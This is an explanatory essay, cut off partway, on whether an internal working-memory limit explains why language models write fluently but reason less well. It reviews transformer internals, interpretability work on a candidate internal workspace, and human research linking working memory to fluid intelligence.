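# Does an internal working-memory limit explain why language models are more fluent than they are good at reasoning?

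## The gap between fluency and reasoning, and where a model could hold information

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything written so far. These models write grammatical, well-organised prose on almost any subject, and given room to work they also solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. But when a model has to answer at once, it can miss problems far simpler than its prose would lead a reader to expect. One proposed explanation draws on the psychological concept of working memory, the system that holds a small amount of information ready for use during a task. People with more working memory tend to reason better. Perhaps a language model also has a small internal store whose size limits its reasoning.

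Large language models can write a polished paragraph on the history of bridge-building but struggle to look up and add a handful of numbers without writing out the steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list in which each of a hundred common five-letter words stood for a whole number between −99 and 99, then named some of the words and asked for the total. When the models had to answer directly, none of those without built-in reasoning could total more than six words with at least 80% accuracy, though the largest had about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training). The models had almost no trouble looking up a number or adding two numbers as separate tasks. When they wrote out steps first, they could total much longer lists. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while R1, a version of the same model trained in written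 reasoning, managed more than a hundred, and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

Telling a model to answer at once doesn't reliably stop it from writing out its reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to show no working under any circumstances and still got long answers a third of the time. Long answers to maths questions often contained worked steps. So they also forced immediate answers by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off a few words later. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, written reasoning seemed to add only 2.7 percentage points on competition mathematics when compared with answers they had merely requested, but it added 16.0 when compared with forced answers.

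This sort of leakage makes direct answers look better than they should, so it cannot explain the failures that Sinha and colleagues saw, and it probably hides part of the gap elsewhere. Even so, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of a set of relatively easy competition problems right when it had to answer without writing anything first. Some multi-step computation evidently happens inside the model. This is silent reasoning, as opposed to written reasoning, in which the model writes its intermediate steps before the answer.

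### Fluency and reasoning as separate abilities

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call it a fallacy to take good prose as a sign of good thinking, as people usually do. They distinguish two abilities that the fallacy confuses. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, including which strings can be words, which words fit which slots, and why "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" needs "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, and it draws on capacities that are not specific to language. They discuss four: formal reasoning (logic, mathematics, new problems), knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a text unfolds, and reasoning about other people.

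Mahowald and colleagues base this distinction on the human brain. The regions that respond to sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic or logic, and some people left with almost no words after a stroke can still play chess and do arithmetic. A neural network may not divide the work the same way, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates this by looking inside the models. The distinction is still useful for describing behaviour. One of Mahowald and colleagues' examples is the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models of the time were sensitive to its form, but could fail to conclude that the semantics had improved when told that the syntax had. Their wider list of failures, which includes GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition, is now out of date.

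Fluency here means producing grammatical, coherent and plausible text. This goes a little beyond formal competence, because writing plausible text requires some knowledge of the world. Reasoning is narrower than functional competence. It means working out an answer that the question does not state, usually through intermediate results. The word-and-number sum is close to a pure case of reasoning, because the prompt supplies all the knowledge needed and even the order of the steps.

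### How a transformer produces text

The language models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in small units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. The way text is split into tokens can affect a model's answers. GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, divides a long number into groups of three digits from the left, leaving one or two digits at the end if the length is not a multiple of three. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models to add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits and to "write just the answer". GPT-5 did noticeably better when the length was a multiple of three, and most of its mistakes that fitted a pattern came from misaligning the two numbers.

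The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 had 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text: it reads the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds some of what it finds to the vector of the current one. The other part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the rule in one line:

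$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for the token at position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are what that layer adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Since layers only add to the stream, later layers can use anything an early layer put there, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

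A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick a token and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass works from the longer text.

Within a forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers. Attention lets a later position read an earlier one, but each layer can read only what the earlier position had computed by that same depth. A result that first appears in layer 60 can therefore influence later positions only from that depth upward. If the model writes the result down, the result re-enters at the first layer as an ordinary token, and every layer can then use it.

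*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on problems such as "*a* = 1 + *b*, and *b* = 2 + 3; what is *a*?" In one format the model writes "b = 5, a = 6", so attention can read the 5 from the text when the model produces the 6. In another it writes only "a = 6", so it has to form the 5 internally or find a shortcut that avoids it. Just before the answer digit, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a value from a model's internal activity) recovered *b* with an accuracy of 0.74. The intermediate value is therefore often present in the activity without appearing in the text, though a probe alone cannot show that the model uses it.

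### Four places where the 5 could be

The most visible store is the context window, the text a model can look back at while it produces the next token. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Context windows*, calls it a "working memory" for the model. It is enormous by human standards. The window of Claude Fable 5.1 holds a million tokens, according to Anthropic's September 2026 product page *Claude Fable 5.1*, and Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The window is limited by its maximum length and by what Anthropic calls context rot, a gradual loss of accuracy and recall as the text grows. Neither limit has much to do with a seven-word sum, because the list of a hundred words and their values takes up a tiny part of any modern window and includes every number the model needs.

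A second candidate is the residual stream at a single position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads and writes, and Elhage and colleagues compare its dimensions to "memory" or "bandwidth". Its width limits how much it can hold, and ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues expect heavy competition for that space because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension could already have written to the stream. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase information that earlier layers wrote.

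It is hard to say how much room that leaves, and two measurements from 2026 seem at first to conflict. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band that carries millions of nearly interference-free channels between parts of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that a trained transformer operates in only a fraction of its width. It measures this with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of activity along one direction. If activity varied equally along *n* directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio would be *n*. The ratio was roughly 170 to 195 through the middle layers, after the researchers excluded a few coordinates with extreme variance.

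The two results are compatible, because the map comes from the model's weights and shows which parts could communicate, whereas the participation ratio describes how activity actually spreads. A capacity limit would concern how many separate facts the stream can hold at one moment in a form that later layers can use, and neither result measures that. A model also has one such vector for every position, and attention can fetch information that a much earlier layer wrote at another position. Anyone who claims that the internal store is small has to explain why these other vectors do not enlarge it.

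The sequence of layers is also a kind of store, because a result has to persist from the layer that forms it to the layer that uses it. This is naturally compared to working memory, since layers are the closest thing a forward pass has to time. The model keeps an intermediate result for a few layers, much as a person doing mental arithmetic keeps a subtotal in mind for a few seconds. Serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, limits this store. If *a* depends on *b*, and *b* depends on something else, each result must be ready before the next step can start. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers for these steps, and a wider vector would not add more.

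The last place a model could hold information is the text it writes on the way to an answer. The idea goes back to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues in 2021 and to chain-of-thought prompting soon after, in which the prompt contains worked examples for the model to follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites an early result in which accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 16% to 47%. This text takes up space in the context window, but the model produces it step by step, with another forward pass for every new token. *Working Memory Management*, a guide to AI agents, uses "working memory" to mean the running conversation and the scratchpad together.

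Space is one limit on written steps. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, can write at most 128,000 tokens in a single reply, and models often become unreliable before they run out of space. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures of 5 steps to 20% on procedures of 95. Mistakes in the text can also lead to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history of a conversation, models without built-in reasoning became more likely to get the next total wrong. This happened even with larger models, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer.

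### Why the choice of store matters

Any of these can reasonably be called "working memory", but the choice changes what the hypothesis is about. If the term means the context window, models have vastly more working memory than people, and a shortage of it cannot explain a failure on seven numbers. If it means the width of the residual stream, the hypothesis is about how many items a model can keep distinct at once. If it means the survival of information across layers, the hypothesis is about the number of steps rather than storage, and it makes different predictions.

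Written text is the hardest case to classify. A psychologist would normally say that pen and paper relieve working memory, not that they are part of it. On that usage, a model that solves the sum by writing out its steps has got around an internal limit, whatever that limit was. Someone who counts the text as working memory would say that the model now has more of it, and would take the improvement as direct support for a capacity limit. The explanation borrowed from psychology needs the narrower usage because it concerns what a model can hold internally during silent reasoning. The candidates are therefore the residual stream and whatever attention can bring into it.

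Even in this narrower form, the hypothesis contains three separate claims:

1. A workspace exists. Inside the model there is a small set of internal representations that many parts of the system can read and write.
2. Reasoning depends on it. If researchers remove the workspace, multi-step reasoning suffers while fluency largely survives.
3. Its size is the limiting factor. With more room in the workspace and nothing else changed, the model would solve problems that it now gets wrong.

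Evidence that a model has a shared set of representations does not show that reasoning depends on them, since they might matter mainly for some other task, such as reporting on the model's own processing. Reasoning might also depend on this workspace without being limited by its size, just as an engine needs an oil pump but a bigger pump would not make the car faster. Ablation, which removes part of a model's activity to see which abilities depend on it, can support the claim of dependence and has already done so for the J-space, a candidate workspace in Claude models. To support the claim about size, researchers would have to vary the workspace's load or capacity while keeping the number of steps and the familiarity of the problem fixed.

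There are four competing explanations for the gap between fluency and reasoning. The capacity view is that a model's reasoning is limited by how much it can hold internally at once. The serial-depth view is that the limit is the number of successive steps available before the answer. The control view is that the model has enough room but is weak at selecting, updating and protecting what it holds. The practice view is that models do well on what their training covered and worse on what is new, which would explain the gap without a fixed capacity limit.

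## What human research shows about working memory and fluid intelligence

The capacity view is inspired by the well-established finding that people who score high on tests of working memory capacity also tend to score high on tests of fluid intelligence. Working memory capacity is how much people can hold in mind and use at once, and fluid intelligence is their ability to solve new problems that they can't answer from learned knowledge. Psychologists agree that the relationship is substantial but disagree about what causes it, and nobody has convincingly shown that increasing people's capacity makes them reason better.

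### How psychologists measure capacity

In the oldest kind of test, simple span, the tester presents digits or words, usually one per second, and the person repeats them in order. In 1956 George Miller estimated that young adults can manage about seven "chunks", meaning units that a person treats as a single thing. Someone who has heard of the FBI can treat the letters F, B and I as one chunk instead of three.

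Seven is probably too high an estimate of how many items people can hold in mind, because they can silently rehearse a list or group its items. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed tests that prevent rehearsal and grouping, and put the limit at about four items. Conway, Getz and colleagues describe a typical test in *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*. People see several coloured shapes for about a tenth of a second, wait about a second, then see another display and judge whether anything has changed. Most people make no mistakes with fewer than four shapes but start to make them with more than four.

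Complex span tests interrupt a memory task with a second task. Engle, Laughlin and colleagues (1999) used one called operation span in *Working Memory, Short-Term Memory, and General Fluid Intelligence*. Participants read aloud a line such as "IS (8/4) − 1 = 1? bear", said whether the equation was correct, and went straight to the next line. After two to six lines, they wrote down the words in order. The arithmetic left little time to rehearse the words, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than 85% of the equations right, so that nobody could score well by neglecting the arithmetic to focus on the words.

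In an n-back test, people see a stream of letters, shapes or locations and say whether each one matches the one *n* places earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, the last K is a match. Some versions include lures, which match a recent item at the wrong distance. People have to replace what they are holding every time a new item arrives, so the test involves a lot of updating as well as storage. (Researchers have also given n-back tests to language models.)

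### How strongly capacity and reasoning go together

Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common. If two tests correlate at .5, differences in scores on one statistically account for 25% of the variance in scores on the other, whatever the cause.

Any single test is a flawed measure of the ability behind it. Operation span depends partly on arithmetic, for example, and everyone has good and bad days. Researchers therefore give people several tests of each ability and estimate what the tests in each group have in common. This common part is a latent variable. The correlation between two latent variables is usually much higher than the correlation between any two tests, for a simple reason:

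$$r_{xy} = \lambda_x \, \rho \, \lambda_y$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between a memory test $x$ and a reasoning test $y$, $\rho$ is the correlation between the latent variables, and each $\lambda$ (a "loading") is the correlation between a test and its own latent variable. If the latent variables correlate at .8 and both loadings are .7, the two tests will correlate at .39. In the same data, the latent variables therefore share 64% of their variance, while the tests share 15%.

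In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) made the best-known claim for a very strong relationship between working memory and reasoning. They ran four studies, with 723, 412, 415 and 594 participants. In one task, described in Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, people saw three letters, such as H, N, C, followed by the instruction "Add 4", and had to move each letter four places along the alphabet to get L, R, G. Correlations between working memory and reasoning were .80 to .90, which means the two shared 64% to 81% of their variance.

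This is impressive, but people have to transform the letters as well as hold them, so the task may not be very different from a reasoning test. Engle and colleagues tried to separate storage from whatever else such tasks involve. They gave 133 undergraduates three complex span tests, three simple span tests and two tests of fluid intelligence that used abstract figures. They needed two latent variables to account for the six memory tests, one for each kind of span, and these correlated at .68. After the researchers removed what the two variables had in common, the remainder of complex span still correlated at .49 with fluid intelligence, while the remainder of simple span had no significant correlation with it. In this sample, at least, the ability to repeat a list did not help predict reasoning beyond what complex span already predicted.

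In 2005, researchers publicly disagreed about the size of the relationship. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle pooled the correlations between pairs of individual tests across many studies. They concluded that working memory capacity shares less than 25% of its variance with general intelligence or with reasoning, which puts the correlation below .5. Two groups replied with higher estimates. Kane, Hambrick and Conway looked at studies that used latent variables and found a correlation of .72, or 52% shared variance. A group led by Klaus Oberauer reanalysed Ackerman, Beier and Boyle's data and found a correlation of .85, or 72% shared variance.

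Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in method, since correlations between individual tests should be lower than correlations between latent variables. The higher estimates are more relevant here because the question concerns the abilities, not any particular test. But even a correlation of .85 leaves more than a quarter of the variance in reasoning unexplained, so "little more than" is an overstatement.

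How general a latent variable is also depends on the tests used to estimate it. In Burgoyne (2025), n-back and complex span tests formed two separate factors, and tests of one kind had loadings close to zero (between −.02 and .03) on the factor for the other. "Working memory capacity" can therefore mean somewhat different things in studies that use different tests. Inferring the capacity of a different kind of system, such as a language model, from its score on a single test is even riskier.

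### What a reasoning problem asks people to hold

The standard test of fluid intelligence is Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each problem is a grid of three rows and three columns, with the bottom-right entry missing and eight possible answers underneath. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, work through an easy example in which every entry combines a shape with some lines. Three rules generate the grid:

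- Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, in some order.
- Each row contains dark lines, striped lines and clear lines, in some order.
- The lines point the same way throughout a row: vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row, oblique in the bottom row.

The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing shape is a square. The missing texture is dark, and the lines must be oblique. Only answer 5 has all three features. The wrong answers are designed to catch people who work out only some of the rules. Someone who works out only the shape rule might choose answer 2 or 8, and someone with only the texture rule might choose answer 3.

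A solver has to remember what she has worked out so far, but not the grid itself, which stays in view. While comparing textures, she has to remember that the shape is a square, and while checking the direction of the lines, she has to remember both "square" and "dark", as well as which features she has already dealt with. Harder problems have more rules, or rules that are harder to spot, and give her more unfinished goals to keep track of.

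Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs to model the difference between good solvers and very good ones. FAIRAVEN performed like the median college student in their sample, and BETTERAVEN like one of the best. BETTERAVEN could manage more goals in working memory, which fits the capacity view. But it could also work out more abstract relations, which is a separate advantage, because a person with unlimited room for partial results would still fail a problem if she never thought of the right kind of rule.

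Another way to describe the load, besides counting partial results, is to count the variables a person has to relate to one another at the same time. Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* that the limit is on this number. Suppose your choice of restaurant depends on how much money you have. This relates two variables. If the importance of the occasion changes how much your budget matters, you have to consider three together, and if hunger makes you extravagant except when you are really poor, you have to consider four. Halford and colleagues put the adult limit at roughly one four-way relation, though they call it a soft limit. In a later experiment, Halford's group asked people to match written descriptions of interacting variables to graphs. Performance got worse as the number of variables increased and fell to chance at five.

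On this account, a task's difficulty depends on its most complex single step, so a long task can be easy. Halford and colleagues give the example of counting peas in a box, which takes many steps but never requires holding much in mind at once. People can often break a hard problem into steps of this sort, a process the researchers call segmentation. The three rules in the Raven problem are independent, so a solver can handle them one at a time. Another rule of the same kind adds a result to remember but doesn't make any single step more complex.

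The word-and-number sum that is so hard for language models is similar. A person who adds the numbers one by one needs to hold only the running total and the next number, however long the list is. A model that has to answer in one forward pass may not be able to do this, but then the number of steps is at least as plausible an explanation for the difficulty as the amount to be held.

Some problems are hard to break into smaller parts. An example from Halford and colleagues is the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." English speakers find it hard to tell who saw, who met and who slept until they have worked out the whole structure. The sentence has only nine words, all of them easy, so the difficulty seems to come from having to fit them together all at once.

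### Four explanations of the correlation

There is some good evidence against the simplest explanation in its basic form, which is that people with more storage reason better because they can keep more partial results. Conway and colleagues recount that in the early 1970s Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked people to hold a few items in memory while they worked on reasoning problems, and found that the extra load did surprisingly little harm. Patients with a digit span of only two coped fairly normally with many complex tasks. Both results would be very odd if reasoning used the same store as repeating digits. Engle and colleagues also found that simple span added nothing to their prediction of fluid intelligence.

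Later work, however, has blurred the distinction between simple and complex span. Simple span predicts fluid intelligence about as well as complex span does when the lists have more than about four items, or when people have to remember locations instead of words. In *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory*, Unsworth and Engle reviewed the experiments, reanalysed important data sets, and concluded that both kinds of test largely measure the same basic processes. They explain the effect of list length by proposing that people can attend to only a few items at once and have to search long-term memory for the others. A long list has too many items to attend to at once, and the sums in operation span displace items from attention. On this view, the ability to retrieve information matters as well as the capacity to hold it.

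Engle and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention control, in which complex span tests and reasoning problems both require people to keep relevant information active despite competing demands on their attention. Conway and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Bunting in support. People did a complex span test in which the items came from the same category (words or digits) for several lists in a row, so that earlier lists increasingly interfered with the current one. The correlation between span and Raven scores rose as the interference built up, and fell when the category changed. The number of items to remember does not explain that pattern. In n-back tests, too, performance on lures predicts fluid intelligence better than performance on other non-matching items.

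Engle and colleagues also rule out the possibility that complex span predicts reasoning because people differ in how well they do the interrupting task. In an earlier experiment, Conway and Engle matched the difficulty of the sums to each person's arithmetic ability, and the correlation between span and reading comprehension did not change. But the 1999 study did not directly test attention control. The researchers inferred it from what remained after they removed simple span, and in a footnote they call the conclusion "at best, an educated conjecture".

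Oberauer's alternative is binding, the temporary links between an item and its place or role. Remembering a list in order requires linking each word to a position, and solving a matrix problem requires linking shapes, textures and directions to places in the grid. If people can keep only a few such links at once, this would limit both their reasoning and their performance on memory tests. *Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence* (Oberauer, Süß and colleagues, 2008) used tests of this ability that required no storage in the ordinary sense. In one, people watched nine words in a three-by-three grid, which showed everything they needed for the task. One word changed every two seconds, and they pressed a key whenever three words in a line rhymed.

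The researchers gave these and other tests to 135 students. The latent variable for the tests without a memory demand correlated at .88 with reasoning, slightly above the .81 for tests that combined storage with other work. Two measures of how much performance suffered when students switched between two tasks, which should reflect attention control, correlated with reasoning at only .34 and a non-significant .21.

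| Tests in Oberauer and colleagues | Correlation with reasoning | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering items while doing another task | .81 | 66% |
| Integrating relations, everything in view | .88 | 77% |
| Switching tasks, general cost | .34 | 12% |
| Switching tasks, specific cost | .21 (not significant) | 4% |

An anonymous reviewer objected that the rhyming task and its companions are just reasoning tests under another name, which would make the high correlation trivial. Oberauer and colleagues reasonably reply that spotting rhymes does not involve drawing a conclusion from anything, but they concede that there is only preliminary evidence that their tests measure the integration of several relations and not just the detection of single ones. The weak results for task switching are a problem for the attention account, but switching is only one aspect of attention control, and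 Bunting's results still need to be explained. The binding account offers an explanation, which is that when earlier lists interfere, people need firm links between each item and the current list to tell the right items from the old ones.

If Oberauer is right, working memory's capacity limit applies to relations, not items. A model might then hold many separate values in its activations but fail to represent which value belongs to which variable.

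The remaining explanation, which Conway and colleagues argue for, is that both kinds of test draw on several general processes and no single one explains the correlation. These processes include holding items in attention, resolving interference, updating, and retrieving items that are no longer in attention. Kovacs and Conway later developed a similar idea into process overlap theory. Godfrey Thomson had made an early version of the argument in 1916. He drew random groups of digits, with each group representing a test and each digit an elementary mental process. Groups that shared digits were correlated, and a general factor appeared even though nothing in the exercise corresponded to general ability.

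This account fits the untidy data rather well. For example, complex span explains some variance in fluid intelligence that n-back tests do not, and some that tests of the four-item limit do not. But a theory with several overlapping processes can be made to fit almost any set of correlations after the fact. Conway and colleagues themselves think the competing accounts differ more in emphasis than in what they predict.

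### Would more capacity improve reasoning?

None of these correlations shows that capacity causes good reasoning. Attention control could improve both capacity and reasoning, or people who are good at finding patterns could use that skill to remember lists. Testing whether the correlation with capacity rises from easy problems to hard ones doesn't settle the question either. The test assumes that the correlation should rise if capacity limits reasoning, because harder problems demand more capacity. But when Frischkorn and Oberauer (2020) simulated people whose performance did depend on capacity, the simulations could produce almost any relationship between an item's demands and its correlation with capacity. Part of the reason is that when nearly everyone fails an item, the scores hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with anything.

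A more direct approach is to increase people's working-memory capacity and see whether they reason better. In a 2008 study that attracted wide attention, Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues tried this with a dual n-back task, in which participants tracked a stream of letters and a stream of locations at the same time. The task became harder when they did well and easier when they did badly. Different groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. All the groups improved on tests of fluid intelligence, and those that trained longer gained more. A control group that took the tests twice without training also improved, presumably through practice, but after 17 days the trained group's advantage was statistically significant.

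The design had several weaknesses, which Conway and colleagues go through in detail:

- The control group did nothing between the two tests, so expectations or familiarity with the laboratory could explain some of the difference.
- The 8-day group took Raven's matrices and improved little. The other groups took a different matrix test, so the apparent effect of longer training is partly a comparison between two tests.
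- People had 10 minutes for that second test, which normally takes 45. The critic David Moody pointed out that most would never have reached the hard problems, so the test may have measured speed on easy ones.
- Trained participants got better at digit span but not at reading span, a complex span test in which people read sentences and remember a word from each.

The last point matters most for the causal claim. If training had enlarged working memory in general, reading span should have gone up too.

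Later studies with better controls mostly found little evidence that working-memory training improves other abilities. Redick and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2013 with a placebo group that practised a different demanding task, and found no transfer to fluid intelligence, multitasking, crystallized intelligence (ability that rests on acquired knowledge and practised skill) or perceptual speed. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme pooled 23 studies with 30 group comparisons in a 2013 meta-analysis. Training produced short-term improvements on memory tasks, but they found no convincing evidence that it carried over to other abilities in healthy adults or typically developing children. A 2015 meta-analysis by Spencer-Smith and Klingberg was much more favourable, but it examined inattention in daily life, which could improve without any gain on matrix problems.

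The failure of transfer is good evidence that practising n-back does not raise fluid intelligence. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that capacity limits reasoning, because the training may not have increased capacity. People can get better at a memory task by learning strategies specific to that task. Strong evidence against the causal claim would require a study in which training raised scores on several unfamiliar tests of capacity but did not improve reasoning.

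### Learning can look like extra capacity

Around 1980, Anders Ericsson and colleagues studied a student who practised repeating digits for about an hour a day, several days a week, for 20 months, and reached a span of 79. He grouped the digits into units that already meant something to him, many of them running times, and combined those into larger groups. When the researchers switched to letters, his span was about six, so his memory store had apparently not grown, but he had learned to fit many more digits into it.

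Chunking works on relations as well as lists. If you treat speed as a single quantity, you no longer have to handle distance and time separately. But Halford and colleagues point out that some of the relations inside a chunk become inaccessible until you unpack it. The choice of description can also reduce how much a solver has to remember in Raven's test. Carpenter and colleagues mention a row in which an arrow points to twelve o'clock, then four, then eight. A solver can remember three positions, or just one rule, "turn by a third of a circle". Someone who has seen rotations before has less to remember, and will perform on the test like someone with a larger working memory.

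Experience may even help explain the limit on working memory, which is usually attributed to a fixed amount of storage in the brain. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tested another possibility by training a small transformer to keep track of symbols. The transformer had full access to all earlier input, so it could not run out of storage. They varied how many symbols it had to maintain at once, while keeping the task's surface complexity constant, and found that the task was harder to learn when there were more symbols.

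Sathe and colleagues suggest that the human limit may have arisen from a similar bottleneck in learning to manage what is stored. Their experiment cannot establish this, because a transformer with perfect access to the past is not much like a brain. But it shows that difficulty can increase with the number of items even in a system with no storage limit. Worse performance when a model has to track more things is therefore weak evidence for a small store, since poor management or too little practice would have the same effect.

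### From differences between people to a gap within a model

The human correlations are about differences between people, so they help predict which of two people will do better on a matrix test. The puzzle about language models is why a single system writes so well but does so much worse at some multi-step problems. Among schoolchildren, hours of sleep might correlate with marks in mathematics, but this would not explain why a particular child is better at French than at mathematics. Lack of sleep might hurt both subjects equally, and the difference might be due to a good French teacher.

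What explains differences in reasoning between people may not explain the limits on any one person's reasoning. If everyone had the same working memory capacity, the correlation with reasoning would disappear because capacity would not vary, yet capacity might still be what stopped everyone from solving harder problems. Capacity could also explain most of the differences between people without explaining why any one of them finds conversation easier than logic.

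Working memory also predicts how well people handle language, which is a further difficulty for the capacity view. In a 1980 study by Daneman and Carpenter, reading span correlated at .59 with scores on a verbal aptitude test. Engle and colleagues found that complex span predicted both verbal and quantitative aptitude scores. These findings don't directly contradict the capacity view, because reading comprehension is different from producing fluent text. But the human evidence doesn't suggest that a small working memory would damage only reasoning and spare language.

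Someone who holds the capacity view can reply that fluent writing is a practised skill. Conway and colleagues note that working memory matters most when people cannot fall back on prior knowledge, and less when skills and strategies guide what they do. A model trained on vast amounts of text might need very little working memory to continue a sentence and much more to solve an unfamiliar problem. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it uses practice to explain much of the gap between fluency and reasoning, and someone who holds the practice view would say that practice can explain the rest too.

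## The view that a small internal workspace limits reasoning

The capacity view requires a store inside the model that holds only a little at a time and that silent reasoning depends on. The best candidate so far is the J-space, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the most important experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Their results are good evidence that a workspace exists and that some kinds of reasoning depend on it, but the evidence that its size limits reasoning is much weaker.

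### Global workspace theory

The search for the J-space started from a theory in neuroscience. In the 1980s Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. In his theory, a small amount of information at a time enters a shared "global workspace", where all the processors can read it. People can talk about this information, reason with it and apply it to unfamiliar tasks, while balance, grammar and other practised skills run without the workspace.

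In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe two signs of such a workspace in the brain. One is a tight limit on capacity. People can use the workspace to attend to only one thing at a time, which is why someone absorbed in a task can fail to see a person in a gorilla costume. The other is ignition, in which a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either sets off widespread activity or dies away, with little in between.

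This idea is close to working memory, but it emphasizes which information the whole brain can access more than how much a person can hold. The theory is also meant to explain consciousness, but the capacity view doesn't depend on whether a model with a workspace would be conscious.

### From the Jacobian lens to the J-space

People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for internal representations that a model could put into words, even if it was not about to. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, works in three steps:

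1. Pick a layer and a position in some text, and nudge the residual stream there very slightly. Work out how the vector in the final layer changes, at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the response to a small nudge in any direction.
2. Average these matrices over many positions in a thousand passages of ordinary text.
3. To read an internal state, multiply it by the averaged matrix and convert the result into a score for every token, as the model itself does after its last layer.

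In symbols:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{r}_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{lens}\left(\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(J_\ell\,\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, $L$ is the final layer, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The norm function rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn a final vector into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the ones that this internal state tends to make the model produce, now or later. In any single text, a pattern of activity might lead to a word for reasons specific to that text, so averaging over a thousand texts is needed to leave only the general tendency.

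*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, and the list shifted towards "legs" and "claws" from layer 25. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and reads every layer as if it were the last. It showed "spider" only after layer 26 on the same prompt.

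In Claude, the lens readings are mostly noise for the first third of the layers. Recognisable concepts appear about 38% of the way through the layers and last until about 92%, after which the lens mainly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this middle band as the workspace.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, a workspace that allowed every combination of these directions would include every possible internal state. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the states they can produce by adding together a few of these directions, usually up to 25, in positive amounts. Any internal state then consists of a J-space part, which is the closest match such a sum can give, and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance in the model's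 activity.

### Swapping one concept for another

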